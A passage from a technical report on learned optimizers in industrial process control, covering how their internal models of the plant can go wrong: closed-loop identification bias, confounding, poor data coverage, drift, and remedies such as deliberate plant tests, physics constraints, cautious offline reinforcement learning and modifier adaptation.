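The idea that good control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator and a system that jointly determine an outcome. They defined the best regulators as those that make the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by entropy. They proved that the simplest of these regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

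To prove this, suppose that one of the best regulators, in some state, sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. Shifting some probability toward whichever outcome is already more common overall would make the outcomes less varied, so the regulator wasn't among the best. All the actions a best regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns an action to each state, a model of the system.

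Critics of the good regulator theorem usually object that its notion of a model is very thin. Richens and colleagues point out that a rule that assigns the same action to every state would qualify. Wentworth's 2021 essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that the proof assumes the regulator already knows the system's state perfectly, so a regulator that only copies its input could count as a model. Conant and Ashby themselves allowed that some regulators are equally good without being models, though "unnecessarily complex". The theorem therefore gives an analyst almost no reason to expect a response belief inside a policy.

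Wentworth offers a repaired version with stricter conditions. The regulator must store what it needs from early information, using as little memory as possible, before later information determines which of many possible tasks it has to perform. If the tasks are varied enough, the best such regulator stores exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early information. In STPA terms, the repaired theorem guarantees a belief about the system's state, while the theorem of Richens and colleagues guarantees a belief about how the system responds to actions. Both theorems require a variety of tasks that a single-purpose optimizer doesn't have.

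Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the generality of Conant and Ashby's theorem by changing what it means to have a model. Their regulator only has to keep itself and its environment within an acceptable set of states, given a suitable starting state. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as readings arrive. They accept that these beliefs may be trivial, as with a doorstop, which can be interpreted as having one belief that never changes.

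An observer could attribute beliefs even to a passive part of a plant. For example, a plate with a small hole in the steam line might keep the outlet below 150 °C at every flow rate, and the observer could say that the plate "believes" the exchanger is within its safe range. Virgo and colleagues take an interpretation more seriously when the attributed beliefs depend on what the controller has learned from its environment. This gives an analyst a reasonable test for sentences that begin "the optimizer acts as if." Such a sentence is informative if it predicts how the setpoint will change when a reading changes, but not if it would fit any setpoint.

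Control engineers have a more precise result called the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham established for linear systems in 1976. In *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (Wonham, 2018), the model represents the outside signals that a controller has to follow or cancel. The integral term of a PID loop is a familiar example. If the exchanger starts losing heat at a steady rate, the integral term grows until it cancels the loss, then stays constant because the error is zero. The heat loss is also constant, so the integral term reproduces its behavior.

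The internal model principle applies only when the control loop meets demanding conditions. In the version that assumes the least about the controller's structure, the loop must remove the error completely and keep doing so when the parameters of the plant, the controller or the outside signals change. It must also settle from any starting condition, and the outside signal must be detectable from the controller's behavior. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, spell out the assumptions behind one abstract form of the principle and find one hard to motivate. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) lists further technical conditions for nonlinear systems, a class that includes most process plants.

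Even where all the conditions hold, the principle doesn't address the belief at issue in the exchanger problem, which is about how the plant responds to commands. In the setup that Baltieri and colleagues describe, the controller models an environment that receives no input from the controller or the plant, so the model doesn't cover that response. A PID loop can cancel a steady heat loss perfectly whether the plant's gain is 4 or 6 °C per tonne, as long as the loop remains stable.

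### Looking inside trained networks

Researchers can also look for a model in a network's internal activity. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. Planning helps because pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network was "model-free," meaning its designers gave it no separate part for predicting what would happen next.

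Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the information came from the network's own processing. When they made the player wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate, as they would expect if the network was searching for a better plan.

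A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the network's internal activity to see how its behavior changed. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 more in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They then added the probes' patterns to the network's activity to try to make it plan the long route. In the first set, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random patterns of similar strength. In the second set, it pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% with random patterns.

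This is good evidence that a policy can form plans and act on them without a built-in model. It is weaker evidence about response beliefs, since the probes decoded what the player would do and where the boxes would go, not a general rule for how the puzzle responds to moves. Sokoban is also fully visible and has no randomness. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

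Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) examined the critic instead. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, they changed one feature at a time in scenes from the survival game Crafter and recorded how the critic's estimate changed. They conclude that the critic had formed a world model after long training. An engineer could test an optimizer's critic the same way by lowering only the flow reading, but a changed estimate would show only that the estimate depends on that reading.

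*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers the environment's dynamics from an agent's reward estimates for each action. The method works for some environments with continuous quantities, such as temperatures, so it fits a plant better than the result of Richens and colleagues, which assumes a finite set of states. It still needs an agent that accepts different goals, and it doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe.

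For optimizers with a learned dynamics model, the more relevant experiment is in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026), which examined IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks trained to predict the next frames of the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered the game state almost as well as more complex probes, and altering the networks' internal representations changed their predictions correspondingly (correlation above 0.95). If the same holds for plants, a simple probe might recover temperatures and pressures from a dynamics model's internal representation.

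All of these probing experiments used games, so they give little idea of how well the methods would work on an industrial controller, though similar work on one may exist. Richens and colleagues also point out that researchers fit a probe to one network and environment and may have to refit it when either changes. For a plant, this could mean new probes after every retraining.

An analyst can learn how a policy uses the flow meter by changing the flow reading, which is easier than using a probe. Probes would be most useful for conditions that no instrument measures, such as fouling. Engineers could train one on the network's activity from just before and just after each cleaning of the tubes. If the probe could tell the two apart, they could replay recorded readings through the network offline, add the "fouled" pattern to its activity and see whether the steam setpoint changed. If it didn't,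 the network's activity would reflect fouling, or something correlated with it, but the network wouldn't be using that information to choose the setpoint.

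## What plant history can and cannot teach a model

Most learned optimizers learn how a plant responds from its history. Engineers train the network on part of the records and test how well it predicts the rest. A network can pass this test and still be wrong about how the plant responds from its first day of use, because the test records come from the same plant under the same control as the training records. This error has three main causes. Controllers were reacting to the readings throughout the records, the plant seldom left its normal range, and operators often acted for reasons that nobody wrote down.

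### How feedback hides the gain

Take a heat exchanger in which each extra tonne of steam per hour raises the outlet temperature by *K* = 2 °C. Let *y* be the outlet temperature and *u* the steam flow, both measured from their normal values. Let *d* be the combined effect of disturbances such as colder feed. Then

*y* = *Ku* + *d*.

A simple controller adds *C* = 0.5 tonnes of steam for every degree that the outlet is below its setpoint, *r*:

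*u* = *C*(*r* − *y*).

Solving the two equations together gives

*y* = (*KCr* + *d*) / (1 + *KC*) and *u* = *C*(*r* − *d*) / (1 + *KC*).

A disturbance that warms the outlet makes the controller cut the steam, so high temperatures and low steam flows appear together in the records. An engineer who fits a straight line to *y* against *u* gets a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of *u*. If the setpoint changes are independent of the disturbances, that slope is

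(*K* var(*r*) − var(*d*)/*C*) / (var(*r*) + var(*d*)).

This is a weighted average of the true gain, *K*, and −1/*C*, which comes from inverting the controller's rule. Setpoint changes move the average toward *K*, and disturbances move it toward −1/*C*. The table uses R² to compare the fitted line with the true gain. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the mean, and negative for anything worse.

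| Variance of setpoint changes | Fitted slope | R² of the fitted line | R² using the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| Equal to that of the disturbances | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Four times that of the disturbances | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.2 |

When the setpoint never moves, the line with the wrong sign fits both the training and held-out records perfectly, because *u* = −*Cy* at every moment. The true gain does badly on the held-out records. More data doesn't help, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of records. Replacing the line with a neural network whose only input is steam flow doesn't help either. The network learns the temperature that usually accompanies a given steam flow, which differs from the temperature that would follow if someone set the steam to that value.

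The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the same result for controllers and processes that change over time: when noise dominates, the estimated process approaches the negative inverse of the controller. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known case from distillation. Returning more liquid (reflux) to the top of a column makes the top product purer. But the records of a column under automatic control showed more reflux with lower purity, because the controller and the operators raised the reflux whenever purity fell.

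### Why a wrong sign is worse for an optimizer

A forecaster can safely use the slope of −2 as long as the same controller keeps running, because low steam will keep accompanying high temperatures and the forecasts will be right. An optimizer that takes over the steam setpoint removes the controller that produced this pattern.

Suppose the optimizer believes that the gain is *K̂*, and the outlet is *e* degrees from its target. The optimizer changes the steam by *e*/*K̂*, which moves the outlet by *Ke*/*K̂* and leaves an error of

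*e*(1 − *K*/*K̂*).

With a belief of 1.2, each move multiplies the error by about −0.67. An outlet 6 °C below its target overshoots by 4 °C, then falls short by 2.7 °C, and eventually settles. With a belief of −2, each move doubles the error, so a 6 °C error becomes 12 °C and then 24 °C until a limit or the safety system stops it. The thermometer is accurate in both cases. In this simple loop, feedback can bring the outlet to its target despite a wrong belief if that belief is positive and greater than half the true gain, but not if it is negative.

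An optimizer that minimizes energy use has a further problem. If its model predicts that using less steam will make the outlet hotter, cutting steam appears to both save money and heat the product.

An estimated gain close to zero is dangerous even when its sign is right, because a controller that divides by it will make enormous moves. Turner and Guiver give this as a reason not to use ordinary neural networks in plant control in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, and they also warn that a reversed gain will close valves that should open. They worked for AspenTech, which was selling an alternative, but both points follow from the arithmetic.

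### Recovering the gain from closed-loop data

Closed-loop records can still reveal the true process under certain conditions. Enqvist's Linköping University lecture slides, *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems*, list the standard conditions for linear processes.

The first is excitation, meaning that something other than the disturbances must move the inputs enough to show how the process responds. Setpoint changes usually do this. The table's first row has none, and nothing else in the records distinguishes the exchanger's behavior from its controller's.

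The model must also describe the disturbances accurately, using what engineers call a noise model. Suppose steam takes one sampling interval to affect the outlet temperature, and each disturbance is unrelated to the one before. The controller can't have reacted to a disturbance that hasn't arrived yet, so comparing each temperature with the previous steam flow gives the right gain. But cold feed may last for hours. The previous steam flow then reflects the same cold feed that is lowering the temperature now, and the comparison is biased again. A good noise model predicts how much of the old disturbance remains. Only the new part is then left over, and it is unrelated to past steam flows. *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification* (Ljung and Forssell, 1999) shows how to specify the noise model to avoid the bias.

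This argument depends on a delay somewhere in the loop, and the equations above don't include one. Engineers also need to know roughly how long the delay is so they can match each command with its effect. Siang and colleagues point out that the delay changes with the feed rate, because material spends longer in the equipment when the flow is low.

Enqvist illustrates the noise condition with 10,000 samples from a simple process under feedback. A model with the right structure for the process but no model of the noise was biased. Adding a suitable noise model made it accurate. A much larger linear model that used 50 past outputs and 100 past inputs was nearly as accurate. This is somewhat reassuring for neural networks that take a long history of both steam and temperature as input, since they can learn how disturbances persist, though they still need excitation.

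A simulation by Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, shows how large the errors from closed-loop data can be. They trained neural models on data from a robot that a controller was steering toward a target, then scored each model on how well it predicted the robot's response without the controller. A score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average. With very little excitation, a model trained directly on inputs and outputs scored −28, even though the data had no noise and the model passed a test with the controller running. In a second experiment with stronger excitation, increasing the noise twentyfold lowered the direct model's score from 82.9 to −7.0, but lowered the score of a model trained by an indirect method only from 86.7 to 60.9.

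Indirect methods measure how the outlet temperature responds to the setpoint rather than to the steam flow. In the exchanger, raising the setpoint by 1 °C raises the outlet temperature by *KC*/(1 + *KC*) = 0.5 °C on average, however large the disturbances are. An engineer who knows that *C* is 0.5 can then solve for *K* = 2. Enqvist warns that any error in the assumed controller, such as ignoring a valve that has reached its limit, carries over into the estimate. When an operator adjusts the steam by hand, the engineer has no known formula to use for *C*.

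Another method doesn't need the controller's formula because it also measures how the setpoint affects the steam. Raising the setpoint by one degree adds 0.25 tonnes of steam and raises the temperature by 0.5 °C, which again gives 0.5/0.25 = 2 °C per tonne. Both methods need setpoint changes unrelated to the disturbances, and they usually need more data than a direct fit with a correct noise model.

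### Reasons that nobody recorded

In a real plant, operators often change setpoints because of disturbances, so the two are correlated. Suppose staff in the storage area phone the control room to say that colder feed is coming, and the operators raise the exchanger's setpoint by one degree for every degree the cold feed would take off the outlet. They also make other setpoint changes, with the same variance, for unrelated reasons. The ratio method then gives a gain of 0.67 °C per tonne instead of 2. Much of the extra steam went to offset the cold feed, so in the records a lot of steam appears to produce only a small rise. This estimate has the right sign but is less than half the true gain, so an optimizer acting on it would overshoot by more each time.

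Statisticians call this confounding. If the plant measures feed temperature, engineers can add it to the model's inputs and separate its effect from the steam's. They can't do this for a phone call, a smell or an instruction from the previous shift. A policy trained to copy the operators has a related problem, because its training data show how often they raised the steam but not what prompted them.

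Siang and colleagues recommend reading plant data alongside shift logs, alarm records and maintenance records, which contain some of the reasons missing from that data. This takes time from people who know the plant, and it works only for reasons that someone wrote down. An analyst can also ask operators when they override the normal setpoint and why. If the model has no input that corresponds to one of these reasons, it may learn a wrong gain.

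### What operators avoided

Even unbiased records cover only the conditions the plant went through. Siang and colleagues repeat an older description of plant data as "data-rich but information-poor," because continuous plants run at steady state by design. Good control makes this worse by removing the variation a model could learn from.

The conditions missing from plant records tend to be the dangerous ones. More heat at the bottom of a distillation column yields more product until the rising vapor holds up the falling liquid and the column floods. Operators stay well below that point. As an invented example, suppose that output is 8*u* − *u*², where *u* is the heating rate, and that operators keep *u* between 1 and 2. Output peaks at *u* = 4. A straight line fitted to the records is never off by more than 0.17 within the recorded range, so it passes any test on held-out records. At *u*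 = 6 it predicts an output of about 32, but the true output is 12. An optimizer using this line would raise the heat as far as its limits allowed.

An ordinary network may be wrong in other ways outside its training range. *A Systematic Approach for Controlling Processes Outside the Training Region* explains that the functions inside some networks level off at constant values when inputs go far beyond that range. For the exchanger, such a network would eventually predict that adding steam had no effect on the outlet, just as the real outlet approached its limit.

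Plant history can lack ordinary operating conditions as well as extreme ones. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes a model of the pressure at the bottom of an oil well, which engineers built entirely from historical data. The records they chose covered pressures of about 75 to 80 kgf/cm². Right after that period, the well ran at around 85 kgf/cm² for over a month, and its steady behavior there was quite different. The engineers added long-run averages from many other operating points to account for this.

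Collecting more routine data can make a model worse. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) warns that in one very large record, uninformative data swamps the informative data. The paper instead combines selected gas turbine records, none of which was fully informative alone.

Buildings are a clear example of poor coverage combined with feedback, because people heat them in winter and cool them in summer. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary recurrent network on records from one building. The network fitted the training data better than their own design, but it predicted higher room temperatures with cooling on than with heating on.

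### Deliberate plant tests

The most direct remedy is to change setpoints on purpose, at times unrelated to the state of the plant. Such changes supply excitation and have no hidden reasons behind them. *Finite-Time Markov-Parameter Identification of LTI Systems Using Non-Causal FIR Models* (2026) uses deliberately injected signals in this way to remove the bias that feedback causes.

Tests cost either production or time. In the exchanger, the standard error of the ratio estimate after *n* independent samples is

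4√( var(*d*) / (*n* var(*r*)) ).

If the setpoint varies as much as the disturbances do, 400 samples give a standard error of 0.2. If the engineers make the setpoint changes a tenth as large to protect the product, they need 40,000 samples for the same precision. Disturbances that last for hours increase both sample counts.

Engineers can keep the controller running during such a test. *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification* (2024) notes that safety or cost often rules out turning it off. Siang and colleagues advise planning each test in detail with plant staff. Google has compared models trained on exploratory data with models trained on routine data in its own cooling systems. But no plant will flood a column or overheat a tube to collect training data on where the danger begins, so tests leave the most hazardous gaps in coverage unfilled.

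### Building in known signs and physics

Engineers often know the sign of a gain before they see any data, and they can design a network that can't violate it. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) describes the basic method, which replaces every weight with its absolute value. Raising an input then can't lower the output, as long as the functions between the layers never decrease. Turner and Guiver's design also lets engineers set a minimum and maximum gain that hold for every input. They report more than 30 industrial uses in polymer production but give few details.

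The constraint has to be part of the network's structure. Some designers instead train the network with a penalty for predictions that break a physical rule. In the building models of *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022), networks trained this way predicted responses in the wrong direction as often as ordinary networks did.

Adding physics to a learned model need not make it less accurate. Di Natale and colleagues represented the effects of heating, cooling and heat loss in a simple physical module and modeled the rest with a neural network. On validation data, the combined model was as accurate as the ordinary network that had confused heating with cooling, and its three-day forecasts were up to 40% more accurate than those of a conventional physical model. A follow-up, *Near-optimal Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Data for Zone Temperature Control* (2022),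 used such a model to train a controller, on the grounds that a controller could otherwise learn spurious behavior.

Constraining a gain to the correct sign doesn't ensure that its size is correct, however. If engineers fit the fixed-setpoint exchanger data with a slope that can't be negative, the best fit is zero. In that model, steam has no effect, so an energy-saving optimizer would turn it off. If they require a gain between 1.5 and 3, the best fit is 1.5. That is close enough for feedback to correct, but the value comes from the engineers' lower bound, not from the data. An analyst should therefore check whether a fitted gain lies on one of its bounds.

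A sign constraint can also make a process model wrong. A network built so that more heat always yields more product can't represent a flooding column, however much data it is trained on.

A full physical simulator can represent such reversals if its equations include them. In *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2022) combined a simulator with reinforcement learning to estimate quantities that a chemical plant can't measure continuously. They used a simulator because estimates based only on records can be very poor in situations the records don't cover. Their estimates agreed with measurements from a real plant. However, detailed simulators take a lot of work, and Di Natale and colleagues describe those for buildings as notoriously hard to calibrate.

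### Staying near recorded behavior

Designers can also accept the gaps in the records and train the optimizer to avoid actions the records don't cover. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed set of records. Its main difficulty, according to *HOFLON* (2025), is estimating the value of actions that don't appear in those records. As with a learned dynamics model, a search for the action with the highest estimated value tends to select actions the network overestimates, and its errors are often largest where it has the least data.

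*Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) summarizes two standard remedies. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions during training. Implicit Q-learning never evaluates unrecorded actions and is meant to choose the best of the recorded ones. DeepThermal, an optimizer for coal-fired power stations, filters its training data for a similar purpose.

Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, tested a version that applies the caution while the optimizer runs. They trained a critic, a model that estimates future reward, on records of 100 simulated start-ups of a polymer reactor. In all of them, the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 K, although the controller could choose anything from 280 to 400 K. The critic predicted held-out start-ups accurately (R² = 0.978),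 but when the optimizer simply chose the action with the highest predicted reward, 13 of 15 start-ups failed.

The critic also estimated its own uncertainty, which grew with distance from the recorded data. When the optimizer subtracted three standard deviations from each prediction before choosing, none of the 15 start-ups failed. The median reward was 13,464, compared with an average of 10,414 in the records, so the optimizer improved on past practice despite the penalty. The penalty had a drawback with a second type of critic. The optimizer then needed at least the same penalty to stay near the data, and it settled 2 K away from the target temperature.

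This is the clearest evidence here that accuracy on held-out records is a poor guide to how safely an optimizer will act, but it comes from one simulated reactor whose properties never changed. The 100 start-ups also used randomly chosen controller settings, which probably gave the critic more varied data than most plants' records would.

The success of cautious methods suggests a reply to much of the concern about wrong response beliefs: an optimizer that makes small moves near recorded conditions may need only locally correct ones. The error formula for the exchanger supports this up to a point, since a belief of 1.2 is good enough there when the truth is 2. Chan and colleagues also derive a bound on how much worse than past practice their optimizer can be. The expected loss is at most

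average of (2*κσ* + *δ*) / (1 − *γ*),

where *σ* is the critic's uncertainty about the actions operators would historically have taken, *κ* is the number of standard deviations subtracted, *δ* is a small penalty on large moves, and *γ* is the weight on future reward. With *γ* = 0.9, the loss is at most ten times the average of the terms in parentheses. The bound is therefore tight where records are plentiful. It assumes that the critic's errors stay within *κσ* in every state the optimizer visits, and Chan and colleagues present it as a heuristic justification and not as a guarantee.

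Feedback and unrecorded reasons can break that assumption even where data are plentiful. In the fixed-setpoint exchanger, the slope of −2 fits thousands of records perfectly, so a method that measures uncertainty by the amount and fit of the data would give an uncertainty close to zero. Caution about unfamiliar actions protects against poor coverage, but not against a familiar action whose effect the model has learned incorrectly.

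A pump failure or a sudden change in feed can also take the exchanger outside the recorded range without any new command from the optimizer, and STPA requires the analyst to consider such worst cases. A design that relies on the model only within that range therefore needs a way to detect that the plant has left it, and a safe way to hand control back. It also needs evidence that the model is accurate within the range. For each setpoint the optimizer can write, the analyst can ask for the range of values in the training records and for at least one deliberate change whose effect matched the model's prediction.

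## How plant changes make a trained model stale, and how well tests detect it

A model with frozen weights can be accurate when it goes into service and wrong two years later because the plant has changed. Most conventional predictive controllers also rely on a fixed model, and engineers have studied the problem in them for longer. In May 2005, Suncor Energy's plant in Fort McMurray, Alberta, began using two such controllers on units that remove sulfur from kerosene and naphtha. Both did well until late 2006, but then sometimes failed to keep the units within their limits. In *Performance Assessment and Model Validation of Two Industrial MPC Controllers*, Jiang, Shah and colleagues (2008) re-estimated how the kerosene unit responded to its setpoints. Two gains that were negative in the controller's model were positive in the new estimates.

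### Unfamiliar conditions and changed responses

A model can stop fitting for two reasons. The plant may have moved to unfamiliar conditions, which were rare in the training records and where the model may never have been accurate. Or the plant's response may have changed, so that the same readings and commands now produce a different result. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of methods for monitoring changing data, uses the usual names, which are virtual drift for a change in the inputs and real drift for a change in the output that follows from given inputs.

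The same event can count as an unfamiliar condition or as a change in how the plant responds, depending on what the optimizer measures. Suppose a refinery starts buying heavier crude oil. If the optimizer reads a density meter on the feed, a simple check on the inputs can flag the heavier crude as unfamiliar. Without the meter, the inputs may look the same while the plant responds differently. Installing an instrument can therefore make a hard-to-detect change easy to detect, though the model still needs training data from the new conditions.

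| Plant change | Effect on the model | Trace in the optimizer's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fouling in a heat exchanger | The same steam gives less heating, so the response changes slowly | Steam flow creeps up for the same outlet temperature, as it also does when the feed is colder |
| Catalyst deactivation | The same temperature converts less feed; operators raise the temperature to compensate, which may eventually take the reactor into unfamiliar conditions | The temperature rise is visible, but lost conversion may appear only in laboratory results |
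| Replaced valve or pump | The response changes overnight if the optimizer sets valve position or pump speed; a flow loop in between hides most of the change | Valve position or motor current shifts on the day of the work |
| Retuned lower loop | A setpoint change has the same final effect but takes a different time to arrive | Only readings taken while the plant is moving differ |
| New feed composition | Both the outlet temperature and the gain may change | None, unless an analyzer or some correlated reading is an input |

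A gain can also change without changing any reading. Suppose the exchanger runs at 10 tonnes of steam per hour and 140 °C both before and after a change of feed, and only the effect of an eleventh tonne is different. Records made at 10 tonnes cannot show this. The optimizer's model is already wrong, but the error has no effect until the optimizer acts on the model.

### What offset correction repairs

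Most predictive controllers have a routine defense against plant changes, which is to add the latest prediction error to the next prediction. In the exchanger, the outlet temperature is *y* = *Ku* + *d*, where *u* is the steam flow, *K* the true gain and *d* the effect of disturbances. The model predicts *Mu* + *b*, where *M* is the believed gain and *b* the correction. After each reading, the controller sets *b* = *y* − *Mu*, so that the model agrees with the plant at the present steam flow. It then chooses the steam flow at which the corrected prediction equals the target *r*:

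next *u* = *u* + (*r* − *y*)/*M*.

This is the same move as in the previous section's error formula, so if *d* stays constant, each move multiplies the error by 1 − *K*/*M*, whatever the size of *d*. If fouling made the outlet 5 °C cooler without changing the gain, the controller would recover in one move. But the correction does not change the gain, so the error shrinks only if *K*/*M* is between 0 and 2.

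Suppose the model uses *M* = 2 °C per tonne and the outlet starts 10 °C below its target. Negative errors in the table mean the outlet is too hot.

| True gain, *K* | *K*/*M* | Error multiplier | Error after one, two and three moves (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 6, 3.6, 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −1.5 | −15, 22.5, −33.8 |
| −1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 15, 22.5, 33.8 |

Many controllers take partial steps to be safe. With half steps the multiplier is 1 − *K*/(2*M*). This is −0.25 for a true gain of 5, so the outlet now settles, but 1.25 for a true gain of −1, so the error still grows. Smaller steps can stop the error from growing when the gain has become too large, but not when its sign has reversed, because the multiplier is then above 1 at any step size.

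The formula assumes that each move takes full effect before the next, so it is only a rough guide to real processes, which have lags and delays. Even so, the behavior of a simulated distillation column in *Detection of Significant Model-Plant Mismatch from Routine Operation Data* (Kano, Shigi and colleagues, 2010) was roughly consistent with it. The controller's model had half the true gain between reflux and the purity of the top product, so *K*/*M* was 2, and the reflux oscillated wildly.

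An error can still cause harm while it is shrinking. If the true gain is 3, each move multiplies the error by −0.5, so an outlet that starts 10 °C below a target of 147 °C goes to 152 °C on the first move. If the limit is 150 °C, that move is an unsafe control action, even though the loop is stable and would soon settle.

Some learned optimizers may lack even this defense. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, note that standard reinforcement learning does not inherently make a controller reach its setpoint without a lasting offset. Son, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Model-plant mismatch learning offset-free model predictive control*, extended the defense by training a network to predict the steady mismatch at each setpoint, so that the controller could start with roughly the right correction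 after a setpoint change. They also kept the ordinary correction, because the mismatch can change as the plant ages.

### Why an economic optimizer needs the right slope

A controller that only has to hold a target can tolerate a gain that is wrong by half, but an optimizer that chooses the target can't. The optimizer compares the benefit of each move with its cost, and the benefit depends on the gain.

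Suppose the exchanger's product is best at 145 °C, and being *s* degrees cooler costs *s*² dollars an hour in lost quality. Steam costs $8 a tonne. One more tonne per hour saves about 2*s* × gain dollars, so it pays to add steam until *s* = 4/gain. An optimizer whose model has a gain of 2 will stop at 143 °C. If fouling has cut the true gain to 0.8, the most economical temperature is 140 °C, and the optimizer is spending $30 an hour on extra steam to save $21 in quality. With offset correction, the model's prediction at 143 °C is exactly right, so its errors there don't show that the optimizer has stopped in the wrong place.

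One possible remedy for a stale model is to refit it to recent data. Bloor and colleagues' survey includes an economic predictive controller that uses reinforcement learning to update its parameters as a catalyst deactivates. But Mandur and Budman (2015), in *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch*, warn that if the model's equations don't match the plant, the parameters with the smallest prediction error may still give the wrong slopes. Alternating between refitting and optimizing is then not guaranteed to reach the plant's true optimum.

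A method called modifier adaptation corrects the slope directly. If the model writes a limit as *G*(*u*) ≤ 0, the corrected version near the current setting *u*₀ is

*G*(*u*) + *ε* + *λ*(*u* − *u*₀) ≤ 0,

where *ε* is the measured value minus the predicted value at *u*₀, and *λ* is the measured slope minus the predicted slope. The cost function gets the same treatment. Engineers can also correct the predicted outputs instead. In the fouled exchanger, *λ* would then be 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 °C per tonne, and the optimizer would move to 140 °C.

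Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016), in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, review modifier adaptation and its central theorem, which is that any point where the procedure settles meets the plant's own first-order conditions for an optimum, even if the model has the wrong structure. *Modifier Adaptation as a Feedback Control Scheme* interprets the method as ordinary feedback that controls the optimality conditions instead of a process variable such as temperature.

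The theorem identifies the point the procedure reaches if it converges, but doesn't guarantee convergence. When the plant's cost and the model's cost are both parabolas, with curvatures *p* and *m*, each full correction multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − *p*/*m*. The ratio *p*/*m* plays the same role as the earlier gain ratio and must also lie between 0 and 2 for the procedure to converge. Designers usually apply only part of each correction, which helps with convergence and with measurement noise.

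Measuring the slopes is the greater difficulty. Marchetti and colleagues call gradient estimation the main bottleneck because the number of experiments grows in proportion to the number of inputs. An optimizer with twenty setpoints might need twenty small trials, waiting for the plant to settle each time, before it could make one fully corrected move. One variant measures slopes only in the few directions that matter most, so it is not guaranteed to find the optimum in the others.

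### Trained controllers in changed plants

Simulations give some idea of how much a plant change worsens a trained controller's performance, though they vary a lot in what they measure. Naug, Quiñones-Grueiro and Biswas (2020), in *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for control of Smart Buildings*, compared a controller they retrained every week with one they did not retrain. Both chose the supply air temperature for a university building, simulated with models trained on the building's records. Over 31 weeks of 2019, the retrained controller used 7.19% less heating energy on average than the building's existing rules, and the static one used 54.88% more.

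Much of the static controller's poor performance came in cold weather. In mid-October the building's air handler switched from one heating coil to another, so the controllers faced unfamiliar temperatures and a changed response at about the same time. The static controller, last trained in warmer weather, kept the supply air too cool, so other equipment had to heat the building. Cooling savings alone would not have revealed this, because the static controller saved 12.81% of cooling energy, slightly more than the retrained controller's 12.61%. The amount of extra heating energy is less certain than the reported decimals suggest, because the model that calculated heating energy had a typical error of about 23%.

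In *DCoPilot*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated 40 days in a data center's server room. The permitted temperature range changed on day 14, and new servers added heat on day 28. Only the new servers could make a process model stale, because the new temperature range changed the controller's goal but not the room. A reinforcement learning controller built for a single configuration needed about ten days of retraining after each change, and its outdated version stayed in control meanwhile. Temperatures went as much as 4 °C outside the permitted range on the researchers' daily measure.

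Their own system avoided the wait by using a network that takes a description of the room, including its heat load and temperature limits, and outputs the weights of a suitable controller. Violations stayed below 0.1 °C through both changes. The system must get the new heat load from monitoring data, and that load must lie within the range covered in training. An added rack of servers is easy to describe this way, but the description won't capture a cooling coil that has been silting up for a year unless someone included the coil's condition in it.

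In the same study, one controller coped much better with new goals than with new equipment. The controller, a language model (the now dated GPT-3.5 Turbo), chose actions by consulting past examples. Its average temperature error was 0.33 °C when only the limits changed and 7.24 °C when the number of servers changed.

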